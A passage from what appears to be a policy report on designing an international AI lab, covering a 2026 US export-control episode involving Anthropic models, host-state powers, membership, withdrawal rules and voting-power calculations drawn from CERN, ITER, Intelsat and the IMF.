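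Commerce had used this kind of private letter fairly regularly, mostly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this one unprecedented in breadth. The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three opinions between 2009 and 2014, and a bill to give it power over remote use was still before Congress. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters did not need review by other departments, as licence applications do, S&P Global (2026) reported.

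America's allies had no part in the decision. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of talks, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* (Chandler, 2026) reports that Britain and the EU lobbied for exemptions. On 26 June the US Commerce Department let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. The exemption covered those organisations' foreign employees, so they regained access before any allied government did.

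Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. A customer with staff in Canada had sued to overturn the order, but private talks settled the matter before any court ruled. In return for the lifting of controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious use. Mythos remained limited to approved American organisations. Anthropic also promised to give federal agencies new models to test before release, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Anthropic then began working with the government to extend Mythos to foreign partners. The administration reportedly finished its framework for future models in August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump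 Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

### Limiting the host state's veto

If the two models had belonged to a joint lab in the United States, the same letter would have shut foreign engineers out of their own project and foreign governments out of models they had paid for, while American staff could have carried on. MacAskill's plan relies on American contractors, so the US government could use a licence requirement to get around the plan's double majority for major decisions. Without immunity or agreed limits, the host state has a veto that the charter didn't give it. An order that blocks only foreigners is worse for the other members than a pause, because it leaves the host as the only user.

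A treaty does not automatically remove this problem. Under the ITER agreement, no member has to transfer technology against its own export controls, and CERN's members may withhold information for security reasons. A host could rely on similar clauses to block access to a model. The United States is also missing from EU Monitor's list of parties to ITER's separate agreement on immunities. The United States granted ITER immunity under a 1945 American statute, which lets the president withdraw it by executive order. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that organisations under that statute have only the same immunity as foreign governments, which does not cover most commercial activity. A lab that sold access to its models from American soil would need stronger protection.

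The host has a fair claim to some power of its own, since its citizens live beside the data centres and it may be able to act within hours, while a council takes weeks. ITER's members dealt with a similar problem by listing the subjects on which the host's law applies. A joint lab's founders could also state in the host agreement that giving members access to a model is not an export.

The Atlantic Council's proposals for American law would also suit a host agreement. An emergency order would need a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, which the government would send to Congress within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewal. In a joint lab, the finding could go to the lab's council instead. The time limit alone would not have helped in June 2026, when the shutdown lasted only nineteen days. A rule that any emergency order must apply equally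 to the host's own officials and staff would do more, because the host would then bear the same consequences as everyone else.

The other members would still need a way to enforce these promises. CERN's members can take a dispute over the convention to the International Court of Justice, whose cases usually last years. ITER's members must first consult each other. They may then ask the council's chair to mediate within 60 days, and can go to arbitration only if both sides agree. A host that ignored its agreement could keep sole use of a model while the dispute went on. The other members would have more leverage if some of the data centres, or the staff who knew how to run the model, were in other countries.

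## Who could join, and how could a member leave?

The founders need rules for admitting countries, for letting members leave and for expelling them. A host that broke its promises might drive other members to leave, and a member that leaked a model might deserve to lose its seat. CERN has sorted countries into ranks for decades and offers an example.

### CERN's ranks and fees

The states that planned CERN could join by ratifying its convention. Any other country needs the unanimous approval of the members, now 25, so any one of them can keep it out. An applicant must also spend at least two years as an associate member before joining, according to a CERN presentation by Tsesmelis, and show that it has a solid base in particle physics and enough industry to benefit. Under the convention, new members also make a special contribution, set by the council, towards machines the others have already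 paid for. The council uses this money to reduce the other members' bills.

Associate members sit on the council but cannot vote or attend its closed sessions, according to CERN. They pay less than full members and get fewer benefits such as jobs and contracts. Observers may attend only the open sessions. The countries with observer status are currently Japan and the United States. Countries without a seat can still sign cooperation agreements and join particular experiments.

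A regular associate member of CERN pays at least 10% of what it would owe as a full member, and never less than 1 million Swiss francs. A country's rank doesn't depend on how much it pays. On the 2026 scale, India pays 18.9 million francs as an associate without a vote, while Estonia pays 2.1 million as a full member with one. If India is paying the minimum rate, full membership would cost it about 189 million francs a year, slightly more than Britain pays. The ten associates on the scale together provide only about 3.5% of the money, so associate membership brings in more countries but does little to fund the lab.

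### Ranks in the AI plans

Petropoulos and colleagues adapt this system for their European lab, but sort countries mainly by how much the others trust them with sensitive technology. Full members would vote and could use models from the lab's upper security tier. Partial members would pay much less and take part only in less sensitive work, such as basic research and cloud products. An existing member would "champion" each applicant and handle the talks, as in a digital trade agreement that Singapore belongs to. Expansion could need a supermajority of all full members and another of the founders, which would give the founders a second vote on expansion for as long as the lab existed.

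MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" starts from the opposite presumption. Forethought's draft treaty invites every other economic area, including China, and lists excluding a willing applicant among the major decisions, so a country that offers the money and accepts the rules seems to get in unless two thirds of the votes go against it. The United States, with 52% of the votes, couldn't keep China out alone. With all eight other founders it would have 67%, barely enough if other countries held and voted the remaining shares. Open admission makes more sense for an AI lab than for CERN, because each new member of Intelsat for AGI also promises not to train large models outside the project without permission.

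A country that stays outside can be "in good standing" if it has verifiably not tried to train a model using more than 10²⁷ operations without permission, and has not launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. Judging whether a country meets these conditions is another major decision, which any four founders can block. Four founders can therefore protect a country if good standing lasts until a vote removes it, or cut it off from AI-related trade if members have to vote to confirm it.

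### What a lower rank should see

Neither plan gives a full list of what each rank may see. The table shows one possible division.

| | Full members | Lower-rank members | Outside states in good standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research results | Everything | Everything except work with dangerous uses | Published work |
| Models | The newest, running on the lab's machines | Released models, and early access to low-risk ones | Released models, with limits on use |
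| Safety reports | Full reports, including test methods | Findings and all accident warnings | Summaries and all accident warnings |
| Weights | At most an encrypted part | None | None |

The lab should mostly give lower-ranked members things it can take back, such as access to a model hosted on its own machines, rather than model weights or methods of bypassing a model's safeguards.

Safety reports need to be shared more widely, because an accident could also harm countries without a vote. A state that had given up training its own models would want evidence that the lab was being careful. If an AI lab copied CERN's rule on closed sessions, its associate members would probably miss the discussions of accidents, which concern them most.

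Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that the lab publish the weights of safe models, license the weights of riskier ones to approved companies, and keep the most dangerous on its own machines. Licensing could undermine the membership ranks, because a company in a partial member state might hold weights that its government had no right to see, and that government could order the company to hand them over.

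### Suspension and expulsion

Two thirds of all CERN members, now 17 of 25, can vote to remove a state that fails to meet its obligations under the convention. A member loses its vote once its unpaid contributions exceed two years' dues, unless two thirds of the members decide that it fell behind for reasons beyond its control.

Neither rule applied to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, because Russia was only an observer with a cooperation agreement. The council suspended its observer status twelve days after the invasion. The five-year agreement renewed automatically unless one side gave six months' notice. In December 2023 the council decided to let it lapse, along with a similar agreement with Belarus (CERN, 2023), and cooperation with Russia ended on 30 November 2024. If Russia had been a full member, the council would have had to find a breach of the convention to expel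 it, and the convention covers physics and money, not war.

CERN cut ties with Russian institutes but let Russian scientists continue if they moved to institutes elsewhere. About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes had worked there before the invasion of Ukraine, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine*. By 2024 the decision affected fewer than 500, and about 90 others had moved, according to Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*. CERN also kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international body in Dubna, near Moscow, but left its 2022 restrictions in place. An AI lab could hardly make a similar exception, since a state that had lost its own access might regain some through an institute on its territory.

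Russia is still a full member of ITER and sat on its council with the other six members in June 2026, ITER (2026) reported. Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions* reports that the EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, told members of the European Parliament that a state can leave only by choice. The agreement in the Official Journal of the European Union (2006) has no expulsion clause, and adding one or ending the agreement early would need Russia's consent. Euratom, as host, can't withdraw, so the EU has to share the project with Russia until 2042 unless Russia chooses to leave.

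*The unpeaceful atom* (European Pravda, 2026) calls ITER a sanctions exception that benefits Russia by giving it access to technology with possible military uses. *Russia's involvement in ITER* (Teodorescu Måwe, 2025), a written question from a member of the European Parliament, also objects to Russia's role but accepts that excluding Russia would endanger the whole project. Russia has built parts including a giant ring magnet and the microwave devices that heat the fuel. CERN could do without Russian institutes more easily than ITER could do without Russia.

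An AI lab could have the same problem with a member that supplies something unique. The Netherlands has the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, so the other founders of Intelsat for AGI would hesitate to expel it even if the charter allowed it.

Petropoulos and colleagues propose penalties that escalate from suspended votes to restricted access to expulsion. Their grounds for expulsion include unauthorised technology transfer and "deliberate obstruction" of the lab's mission. The first is fairly easy to define, but the second is vague enough that a government could be accused of it for repeatedly voting against training runs it thought unsafe. The charter should state that no vote in the council counts as obstruction.

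### Three ways out

ITER members could not give notice to leave for the first ten years, which ended in 2017. A member that gives notice now leaves at the end of the following financial year, so leaving takes between one and two years. It still owes its share of the construction cost and, if it leaves while the reactor is operating, its share of the dismantling cost. It keeps irrevocable licences to use the project's inventions in publicly funded fusion research, and the remaining members keep the same rights to its inventions.

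Britain's exit from Euratom left far more to negotiate. Euratom uses the EU's withdrawal rule, which allows two years for talks. Britain gave notice in March 2017, together with its notice to leave the EU, and left in January 2020. Before the transition period ended that year, it set up its own inspections of civil nuclear material and signed new nuclear trade agreements with the United States, Canada and Australia. Euratom formally owned the enriched uranium and plutonium in Britain's civil programme, so the two sides had to agree to transfer it. Britain also had to buy the inspection equipment Euratom had in Britain. In 2019, the European Commission signed a new contract to keep running JET, a fusion machine in Oxfordshire that European countries operated together.

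Leaving Euratom also took Britain out of ITER. In September 2023 the government decided not to rejoin Euratom's research programme, because British firms had missed out on too many large construction contracts. Any new formal link with ITER would need the consent of its founding members, including Russia, according to Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* (2023).

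The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is much easier to leave. Under Article X, a state may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons, but nobody has to accept them.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. It gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it declared that it had to wait only the one remaining day. Other members disputed this, and they have never formally settled whether North Korea is still in the treaty.

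North Korea gained much of its nuclear knowledge as a member of international bodies. Its scientists trained in Soviet institutes, including the one in Dubna, from the 1950s, and it belonged to the IAEA from 1974 to 1994. While in the NPT, it also ran a reactor that left it with about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which IAEA inspectors monitored from 1994. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and then left the treaty. Article X, the withdrawal clause, didn't require it to give anything up, and it extracted plutonium from the rods and tested a bomb in 2006.

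### An exit clause for an AI lab

Three months' notice would give a departing member enough time to copy almost anything the lab owned. The lab should therefore close that member's access to unreleased models and research as soon as the member gives notice. A government planning to leave might copy what it wanted before giving notice, so the lab would also need records of who had downloaded what.

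A member that leaves should keep paying for longer, at least until the end of any training run or chip contract that the council approved before the member gave notice. Otherwise the remaining members would have to make up the difference. If Germany left CERN, for example, the others would have to pay about 26% more to keep the same budget. A lab with shares also needs a way to set the price for buying them back. Their market value could change enormously with each new model, so a simpler formula, such as what the member paid minus its share of the losses, would cause fewer disputes.

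Data centres on the leaver's land are harder to deal with. The lab could erase its models from the machines and sell the chips to the leaver, or rent the site under a contract like the one for JET. Both options depend on the leaver's cooperation, which is a reason to copy ITER and forbid the main host from withdrawing. A leaver might also hold part of an encryption key, which the lab would have to replace.

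Staff on loan from a departing member's government would go home, but the lab could keep people it employed directly, whatever their nationality. CERN's treatment of Russian scientists is a precedent for this.

A departing member can't hand back what it has learned, so the charter can only restrict how it uses that knowledge. ITER's members may use technology from the project only for peaceful purposes, and withdrawal doesn't cancel existing obligations. An AI lab's charter could also ban former members from training large models for several years, with inspections continuing after they leave. In Intelsat for AGI, a former member that started training such models without permission would lose its good standing, which could serve as a penalty.

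### Easy or hard to leave

Governments will join more readily if they can leave. Few parliaments would want to commit billions for ten years to a technology that changes every few months, and a member that came to think the lab reckless shouldn't have to keep paying for it. A believable threat to leave also gives a member bargaining power, especially in a deadlock. An exit clause need not lead to many exits. Since 1961, CERN's members have been able to leave with one to two years' notice, but only Yugoslavia and Spain have done so, according to CERN's *Our Member States*, and Spain rejoined in 1983. CERN may be a weak guide for an AI lab, though, because it publishes its results, so a member gains nothing by taking them and leaving.

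The case for making it hard to leave is stronger when members give up something to join, as the smaller founders of Intelsat for AGI would. If the United States could leave with half the data centres once the project had built AGI, the smaller founders would have neither the joint models nor national programmes of their own. They would therefore want strict exit terms, but the United States is the least likely to accept them because it would have the most to gain from leaving.

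The founders could make leaving harder over time. ITER did the reverse and barred members from leaving for the first ten years, partly because most of the cost of a reactor comes during construction. An AI lab's most dangerous knowledge would probably come later, so members could leave on short notice until the lab trained a model above a set level of capability. After that, leaving would require long notice, continuing payments and inspections. Some members might leave just before the lab reached that level, but they would take much less with them than if they left after it.

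## Should votes follow money, population or equality?

A charter can give every state the same number of votes, give more votes to states that contribute more money, or give more to states with more people. Most working organisations mix these principles, because some members would refuse the results of using any one alone.

The argument for equal votes starts from sovereignty. No government has a right to rule another, so none should have more votes in a body that binds them all. The argument is stronger when the members share a danger. A model that helped someone make a new pathogen would threaten New Zealanders as much as Americans, and New Zealand could not cut its exposure by paying less towards the lab.

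Allocating votes by contribution attracts the states that could build alone, which have little reason to fund a project that others control. Forethought blames equal voting for the failure of the International Trade Organization, which governments planned in the 1940s but never set up. GATT, the trade agreement that survived from the same plan, also had equal votes, but Western powers joined it. It was mostly a forum for negotiation and was easy to leave. They also accepted equal votes in the UN General Assembly, but made sure that its resolutions would not bind them. Powerful states seem to tolerate equal votes mainly where losing a vote does them little harm, which would not be true of a vote on releasing model weights.

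The argument for weighting votes by population is that governments only represent people. If every country has an equal vote, a citizen of Luxembourg counts for more than a hundred times as much as a citizen of Germany. AI could change the work and safety of individuals everywhere, so it seems odd to count countries rather than people. One difficulty is that a government votes on behalf of its people whether or not they chose it.

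The table applies each principle to five of the nine founders in MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", using rough figures for population and economic output. Output stands in for money, on the assumption that richer countries pay proportionally more.

| | Equal votes | By population | By economic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11% | 45% | 60% |
| Japan | 11% | 16% | 8% |
| Germany | 11% | 11% | 10% |
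| Netherlands | 11% | 2% | 3% |
| New Zealand | 11% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

Germany's share of the votes would be about the same under all three rules. The United States would have a majority only if votes followed output, and New Zealand would have meaningful influence only if votes were equal. Vote shares under a population rule also depend heavily on who joins. If India became a tenth member, it would hold about two thirds of the votes by population but only 7% by output. The founders would probably reject a population rule on its own unless they also meant to keep populous countries out.

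### One state, one vote at CERN

Under the CERN convention, each member state has one vote in the council, and most decisions need only a simple majority of the states voting. The budget needs two thirds of the states voting, and the scale that sets each member's contribution needs two thirds of all members. The scale is based on each country's average national income over three years. Germany pays about a fifth of the total but has one of the 25 votes. In theory, the 17 members that contribute the least could pass a budget against the eight that contribute the most.

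The convention gives the large payers some protection. The council can cap the percentage that any state pays towards a programme, and can change the cap later only if no participating state votes against the change. States choose which programmes to join, apart from a basic one, and only participants vote on most programme business. The council's rules of procedure, last revised in June 2023, also let it require consensus for decisions of major importance (CERN, 2023). In practice the council aims to get as close to unanimity as it can, according to CERN's *Our Governance*.

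Forethought reports that outside observers pushed for weighted votes when governments designed CERN, and that the choice of equal votes was controversial. Equal voting has lasted for seven decades, probably in part because CERN does no military work and publishes its results. A large member that is outvoted loses some money but no secrets. An AI lab could run separate programmes, for example by letting a state join work on medical models but not on models that can attack computer networks. States outside the second programme would still be exposed if its models leaked, so they would have a fair claim to vote on its security.

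### Votes by contribution at ITER, Intelsat and the IMF

The ITER agreement in the Official Journal of the European Union requires the members' votes to "reflect their contributions" and leaves the weights to the council's rules. Those rules give the EU about 45.6% of the vote and each of the other six members 9.1%. The weights apply only when the members fail to reach consensus, and only on questions such as the annual budget, senior appointments and patents. Twelve kinds of decision, including the total budget, the cost shares and the choice of director-general, need unanimity, so India has as much say on them as the EU.

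Intelsat tied votes to use. Under its 1964 interim agreements, members' shares depended on their international telephone traffic. Domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, which helped the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 60.1%, according to Forethought's study of Intelsat, and the rules kept it above 50.5% however many countries joined. Fourteen important decisions needed 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree, although a time limit weakened this protection.

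The smaller members accepted these terms partly because the United States had promised to renegotiate them. The permanent agreement (United Nations, 1981) gave each member one vote in two of the three governing bodies. The third, a board of governors, ran the system and still weighted votes by use, but no governor could cast more than 40% of them. The board divided any excess equally among the other governors. Suppose four members' use would give them 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the votes. The largest member's share drops to 40% and the others gain five points each, which raises the smallest member's share by half and the second largest's by a quarter.

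When the board could not agree unanimously, a substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, however many votes they held. The second route limited the strongest member's power. A country with 40% of the votes could stop the others from reaching two thirds, but it needed three other governors on its side to block a decision.

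The IMF allocates votes mainly by financial contribution. Each member's quota sets how much it must pay in and, together with some basic votes, its voting power. The quota also influences how much the member can borrow. A formula guides the quotas, using output, openness to trade, the variability of a country's receipts and its reserves. It then raises the result to the power of 0.95, so a country whose raw figure is ten times another's ends up with a figure only about 8.9 times as large.

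Basic votes are equal for every member. The IMF's founders gave each state 250 basic votes, plus one vote for every 100,000 US dollars of quota. A fixed number of votes matters less as quotas grow, so an amendment published by the Australian Parliament replaced the 250 with 5.502% of all votes, divided equally among members. An IMF report lists a greater voice for low-income countries as one of the reform's main aims.

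Each of the IMF's 191 members gets about 0.029% of the votes as basic votes. That is trivial for the United States, which has 17.42% of the quotas and 16.49% of the votes, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*. It matters more to a group of 17 African countries, including Ethiopia and Kenya, which share one board seat and 1.40% of the votes. Over a third of those are basic votes. If a joint lab's founders want to guarantee small members a minimum share of the votes, they should likewise set it as a percentage, because AI budgets grow much faster than IMF quotas.

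### Double majorities and chambers

EU governments combine equality with population. Most laws need the support of 55% of the member states, now 15 of 27, representing 65% of the EU's people. The population test stops the 15 smallest states from passing a law with about a seventh of the population behind them, and the state test stops the five largest from passing one alone. A proposal that misses the population test still passes unless at least four states vote against it, so the three largest can't block laws by themselves. Decisions on tax and security need unanimity.

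Intelsat's members could amend their treaty with the support of two thirds of the states holding two thirds of the investment, or of 85% of the states regardless of investment, Forethought reports. MacAskill's rule for major decisions also counts both states and investment, but it has no equivalent of the 85% option, so a single large investor can always block a decision.

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, divides its 36-seat council into four chambers by interest. Three chambers have four members each: large consumers of the minerals found there, large investors in seabed mining, and countries that export the same minerals from land. Developing states form the fourth. Substantive decisions need two thirds of the whole council and fail if a majority of any chamber opposes them. Three of the four investors can therefore block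 a decision that the other 33 states support. Decisions on sharing the benefits of mining require agreement by all.

The chambers date from 1994, when governments rewrote the mining rules largely to satisfy the United States and other rich countries. Forethought reports that the United States stayed out because developing countries would not accept the weighted voting it wanted. This is probably only part of the explanation. President Clinton signed the 1994 agreement, which reserves a seat for the United States in the consumers' chamber, but the Senate has never approved it. Senate opponents have objected to paying royalties to an international body as well as to the voting rules.

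The absence of the United States has had practical effects. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in international waters. If a joint lab lost its strongest AI power because of the voting rule, it would face a worse version of this problem, because that country could build the models itself.

### Evidence on legitimacy and compliance

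Forethought's overview lists high compliance as a strength of unanimity and lower compliance as a weakness of weighted voting. Both claims rest on theory, and the overview cites no measurements of compliance under different rules. A government should find it easier to carry out a decision it could have blocked, while one outvoted by a richer state may be slow to comply. Compliance data would be hard to interpret anyway, since like-minded states may both choose unanimity and comply readily.

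There is a little more evidence on legitimacy. In Panke, Polat and Hohlstein's survey, delegates rated organisations as more legitimate if they were regional, gave access to outside groups, or had members who debated seriously. The factors that Forethought reports do not include how votes were distributed. Developing countries complain that they have too little say at the IMF and the World Bank. They stay in both, but that may show only how much they need the loans.

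Western allies seem willing to accept weighted voting. The United Kingdom and the Netherlands both joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where they have about 3% and 1% of the votes. Forethought draws this conclusion tentatively and notes that states may accept weighted votes only in banks, or only where members contribute a lot of money. A joint AI lab would normally meet the second condition. Unlike a small shareholder in a bank, though, a small member of an AI lab would risk more than its money, because it would also have to live with whatever the lab released.

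Recent events at the IMF suggest that members with large voting shares don't always comply either. In 2023 the members agreed to raise all quotas by half, a change that needed 85% of the votes and so could not have passed without the United States. The increase takes effect once members with 85% of the quotas have consented. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% had done so, the IMF reported. The United States had not, and without it the rest can reach only 82.58%. Congress left the increase out of a spending bill it passed in March 2026, the Reuters journalist David Lawder reported, although the Treasury still promised to seek approval. By October the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was saying that the IMF had sufficient resources, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). A joint lab whose budget depended on one legislature could likewise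 stall halfway through building a data centre.

### Compute, talent and chips

ITER offers a precedent for counting contributions other than cash. Its agreement counts components, services and loaned staff at values the members have estimated in advance. Only a unanimous council can update the contributions, so a member whose magnets cost twice the estimate does not automatically gain votes.

Compute fits this model fairly well. The lab could credit a member with what the same amount of calculation would cost on the open market, and reset the price every year as chips improve. It should give the credit only after the member delivers the computing time. Otherwise a government could gain votes for a supercomputer that it later kept for its own researchers.

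Talent is harder to credit, because governments do not own their researchers. If the lab hires a Canadian directly, Canada has not contributed that person, and counting staff by nationality would reward countries that had educated people and then lost them. ITER counts only the staff that members second to it. An AI lab could do the same and value each person at a standard salary, but the best AI researchers earn far more than any civil service scale allows, so a country that lent a famous team would get too little credit.

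Chip supply should probably not count towards votes if the lab pays the market price. The Dutch firm that makes the most advanced lithography machines would be selling to the lab, not contributing to it. The Netherlands does have the power to refuse supply, and Forethought notes that the United States depends on allies more for AGI than it did for satellites. Chambers like the Seabed Authority's may be a better way to recognise this power. Chip-supplying states could form a chamber with a say on a few matters, such as who may buy the lab's hardware, so nobody would have to decide how many votes their leverage is worth.

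Basing votes on use, as Intelsat did, would be a mistake for an AI lab. Telephone traffic was hard to fake, but a government could run thousands of AI agents on pointless tasks to raise its share of the vote. The heaviest users would also tend to want the fastest releases.

### Changing the weights

Fixed voting weights go out of date as members' contributions change. Forethought's overview quotes a complaint that the United States has more influence at the World Bank than its current costs justify, because votes follow ownership shares that matched contributions only at the founding. MacAskill's plan sets the American share at 52%, which could become outdated in the same way if other members later paid for most of the training runs.

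Intelsat's operating agreement reset members' shares every 1 March, without a vote, using each member's charges over the previous six months. Members whose share rose paid those whose share fell, based on the satellites' book value. The new voting weights took effect on the board only at the next annual meeting, so nobody could buy extra votes the week before a decision. According to Justice Canada, the IMF must review quotas at least every five years but can change them only with 85% of the votes. Members who would lose from a change can therefore often block it. IMF members now disagree about whether the 2008 quota formula still works and have agreed to develop a new one.

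An automatic reset suits AI better, but two parts of Intelsat's version would need changing. Satellites are worth roughly what they cost minus wear, whereas a successful model might be worth a hundred times its training bill, so a member whose share fell would be selling it for far less than it was worth. Sudden shifts in control could also be dangerous while a model is in training. The IMF (2026) principles for future reforms warn against "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review. But a limit can be too tight. If no share could grow by more than a fifth in a year, a member that deserved to go from 10% to 30% would need about six years. If shares could grow by half each year, it would need three.

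### A voice for those outside

None of these principles gives a vote to a country that hasn't joined, though a released model could reach it within hours. MacAskill reserves 10% of equity for outside countries in good standing. The shares would bring them income, but even if they carried votes, those countries could not block a major decision.

If outsiders had full votes, a rival building its own models would gain from voting against every training run, and a country that could vote without paying would have less reason to join. A seat without a vote, but with the right to speak, see safety findings and demand a written answer, would avoid most of these problems. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, goes further. According to Forethought, its board has five seats for developing countries, five for donors, and one each for civil society, the vaccine industry and research institutes. Intelsat let any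 five small members from one region claim a board seat regardless of their shares, up to two seats per region and five overall.

Outside states that don't train frontier models themselves could choose a shared representative for an AI lab in a similar way. They might reasonably ask for an actual vote on one question, whether to release model weights, because they could do least to protect themselves after that decision.

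## How much influence does a share of the votes give?

In 1958 Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, but its vote could never change a result. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and a proposal needed 12. The other five countries all had even numbers of votes, so no combination of them could total 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have mattered. Voting theorists call a member in this position a dummy.

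A member's influence depends on its share of the votes, the threshold for passing a decision, and how the other votes are split. Theorists measure this influence with power indices, which the founders of a joint lab could calculate for any voting rule before agreeing to it.

### Counting decisive votes

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, published the basic method in 1946. The American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965 without knowing of Penrose's work, according to Felsenthal and Machover's *A Priori Voting Power* (2003). The method calculates how often one member's vote would decide the result if every member voted yes or no by tossing a coin.

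In the 1958 Council, the five members other than Belgium could vote in 32 different ways. Belgium was decisive in six of these, when the others had cast 10 or 11 votes in favour. That required two of the three large countries and the Netherlands, with or without Luxembourg. France was decisive in ten combinations of the other members' votes, when they had cast between 8 and 11 in favour.

For a council of n members, let d(i) be the number of combinations in which member i is decisive. Two measures follow:

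Penrose measure of i = d(i) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

Normalised Banzhaf index of i = d(i) / (d(1) + d(2) + … + d(n))

The Penrose measure is the probability that a member's vote decides the result, so Belgium scores 6/32, or about 19%. The Banzhaf index is a member's share of all decisive votes, so the members' scores add up to 100%.

Luxembourg was on the winning side half the time by luck, so counting how often a member wins would be a misleading measure of its influence. Felsenthal and Machover explain the Penrose measure with a bet. Suppose a person will gain £1 million if a proposal passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and knows nothing about the members' views. The most that person should pay to control a member's vote is that member's Penrose measure times £1 million, which is £312,500 for France, £187,500 for Belgium and nothing for Luxembourg.

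The Shapley–Shubik index, which two American game theorists proposed in 1954, imagines the members joining the yes side one at a time in random order. The member whose votes bring the total up to the threshold is pivotal, and the index is the share of all possible orders in which that happens:

Shapley–Shubik index of i = the sum, over every set S, of s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!

Here S is any set of s other members that cannot pass a decision without i but can with it. Belgium has six such sets. Three have three members and contribute 12/720 each, and three have four members and contribute 24/720 each, for a total of 15%.

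| 1958 Council | Share of votes | Penrose measure | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany, Italy (each) | 23.5% | 31.3% | 23.8% | 23.3% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 11.8% | 18.8% | 14.3% | 15.0% |
| Luxembourg | 5.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two indices give similar results here, but Felsenthal and Machover argue that they measure different things. The Penrose and Banzhaf measures describe a member's influence over whether a proposal passes. The Shapley–Shubik index estimates how much of a fixed prize a member can expect if the winners divide it. The release of a dangerous model would affect every member regardless of how it voted, so the Penrose and Banzhaf measures suit most of a joint lab's decisions better. The Shapley–Shubik index might suit a vote on how to divide contracts.

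### One large member and six small ones

Suppose a lab gives one member five votes and six others one vote each, roughly matching how ITER's members share its construction costs. The large member has 45% of the votes. If a proposal needs six of the 11 votes to pass, the large member decides the outcome unless the six others all vote the same way, so its vote is decisive in 62 of the 64 ways they can vote. A small member's vote is decisive in only two of the 64 ways the other members can vote: when the large member is the only other supporter, and when it is the only opponent.

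If the threshold rises to eight, the large member needs three others to vote with it, but nothing can pass without it because the six others have only six votes.

| | 6 of 11 needed | 8 of 11 needed |
|---|---|---|
| Large member's Penrose measure | 97% | 66% |
| Each small member's Penrose measure | 3% | 16% |
| Large member's Banzhaf index | 84% | 41% |
| Each small member's Banzhaf index | 2.7% | 9.8% |
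| Large member's Shapley–Shubik index | 71% | 57% |
| Chance that a proposal passes | 50% | 33% |

The large member's Banzhaf index halves when it gains a veto. A distinction that the American sociologist James Coleman drew in 1971, between the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it, helps explain this. The power to prevent is the proportion of passing proposals that a member could have stopped by changing its vote. The power to initiate is the proportion of failing proposals that it could have rescued. With six votes needed, the large member scores 97% on both. With eight needed, it can block every proposal but could rescue only 49% of failing ones. A government that mainly fears a reckless release would benefit from the higher threshold, while one that wants its own projects approved would prefer the lower one.

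The fall from 84% to 41% also exaggerates the change. Felsenthal and Machover warn against comparing normalised Banzhaf scores across different voting rules. In a council of three equal members, each scores a third under both majority voting and unanimity, even though each is decisive half the time under majority voting and a quarter of the time under unanimity. The Penrose measure is the right one for such comparisons, and it puts the large member's loss of influence at about a third.

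### The votes ITER's founders drafted

ITER's founders endorsed draft rules that divide votes more evenly than construction costs. Forethought's figure of 45.6% for the EU matches its share of those costs, but Forethought could not find the council's rules of procedure. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) includes a draft of those rules from April 2006. During construction, the draft gives three of the nine votes to Euratom, the EU's member body, and one to each of the other six members. A decision needs six votes. The Commission describes the aim as reflecting contributions without letting any member predominate. The founders left room to refine the draft before the council adopted it.

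Under the draft, Euratom needs the support of three other members to pass a decision, and the other six can outvote it if they all act together. Euratom pays 45% of the cost and has 33% of the votes. It scores 38% on the Banzhaf index of voting power, compared with about 10% for each of the other members.

Once the reactor operates, the draft gives Euratom six votes, Japan and the United States three each, and China, India, Russia and South Korea two each. A decision needs 11 of the 20 votes, from at least four members. The six members other than Euratom all have the same influence, although Japan and the United States have more votes than China and bear a larger share of the costs (13% each, against 10%). A decision passes if Euratom and any three others support it, or if any five others support it without Euratom. Having three votes rather than two therefore never changes a result, and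 Euratom scores 28% on the Banzhaf index while each of the others scores 12%.

Weights can go wrong this way whenever membership changes. Luxembourg gained power when new countries joined the European Community or Union in 1973, 1981 and 1995, which Felsenthal and Machover attribute mostly to blunders in allocating votes. A lab that expects new members should recalculate everyone's influence before each one joins.

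### A veto from 16.49% of the votes

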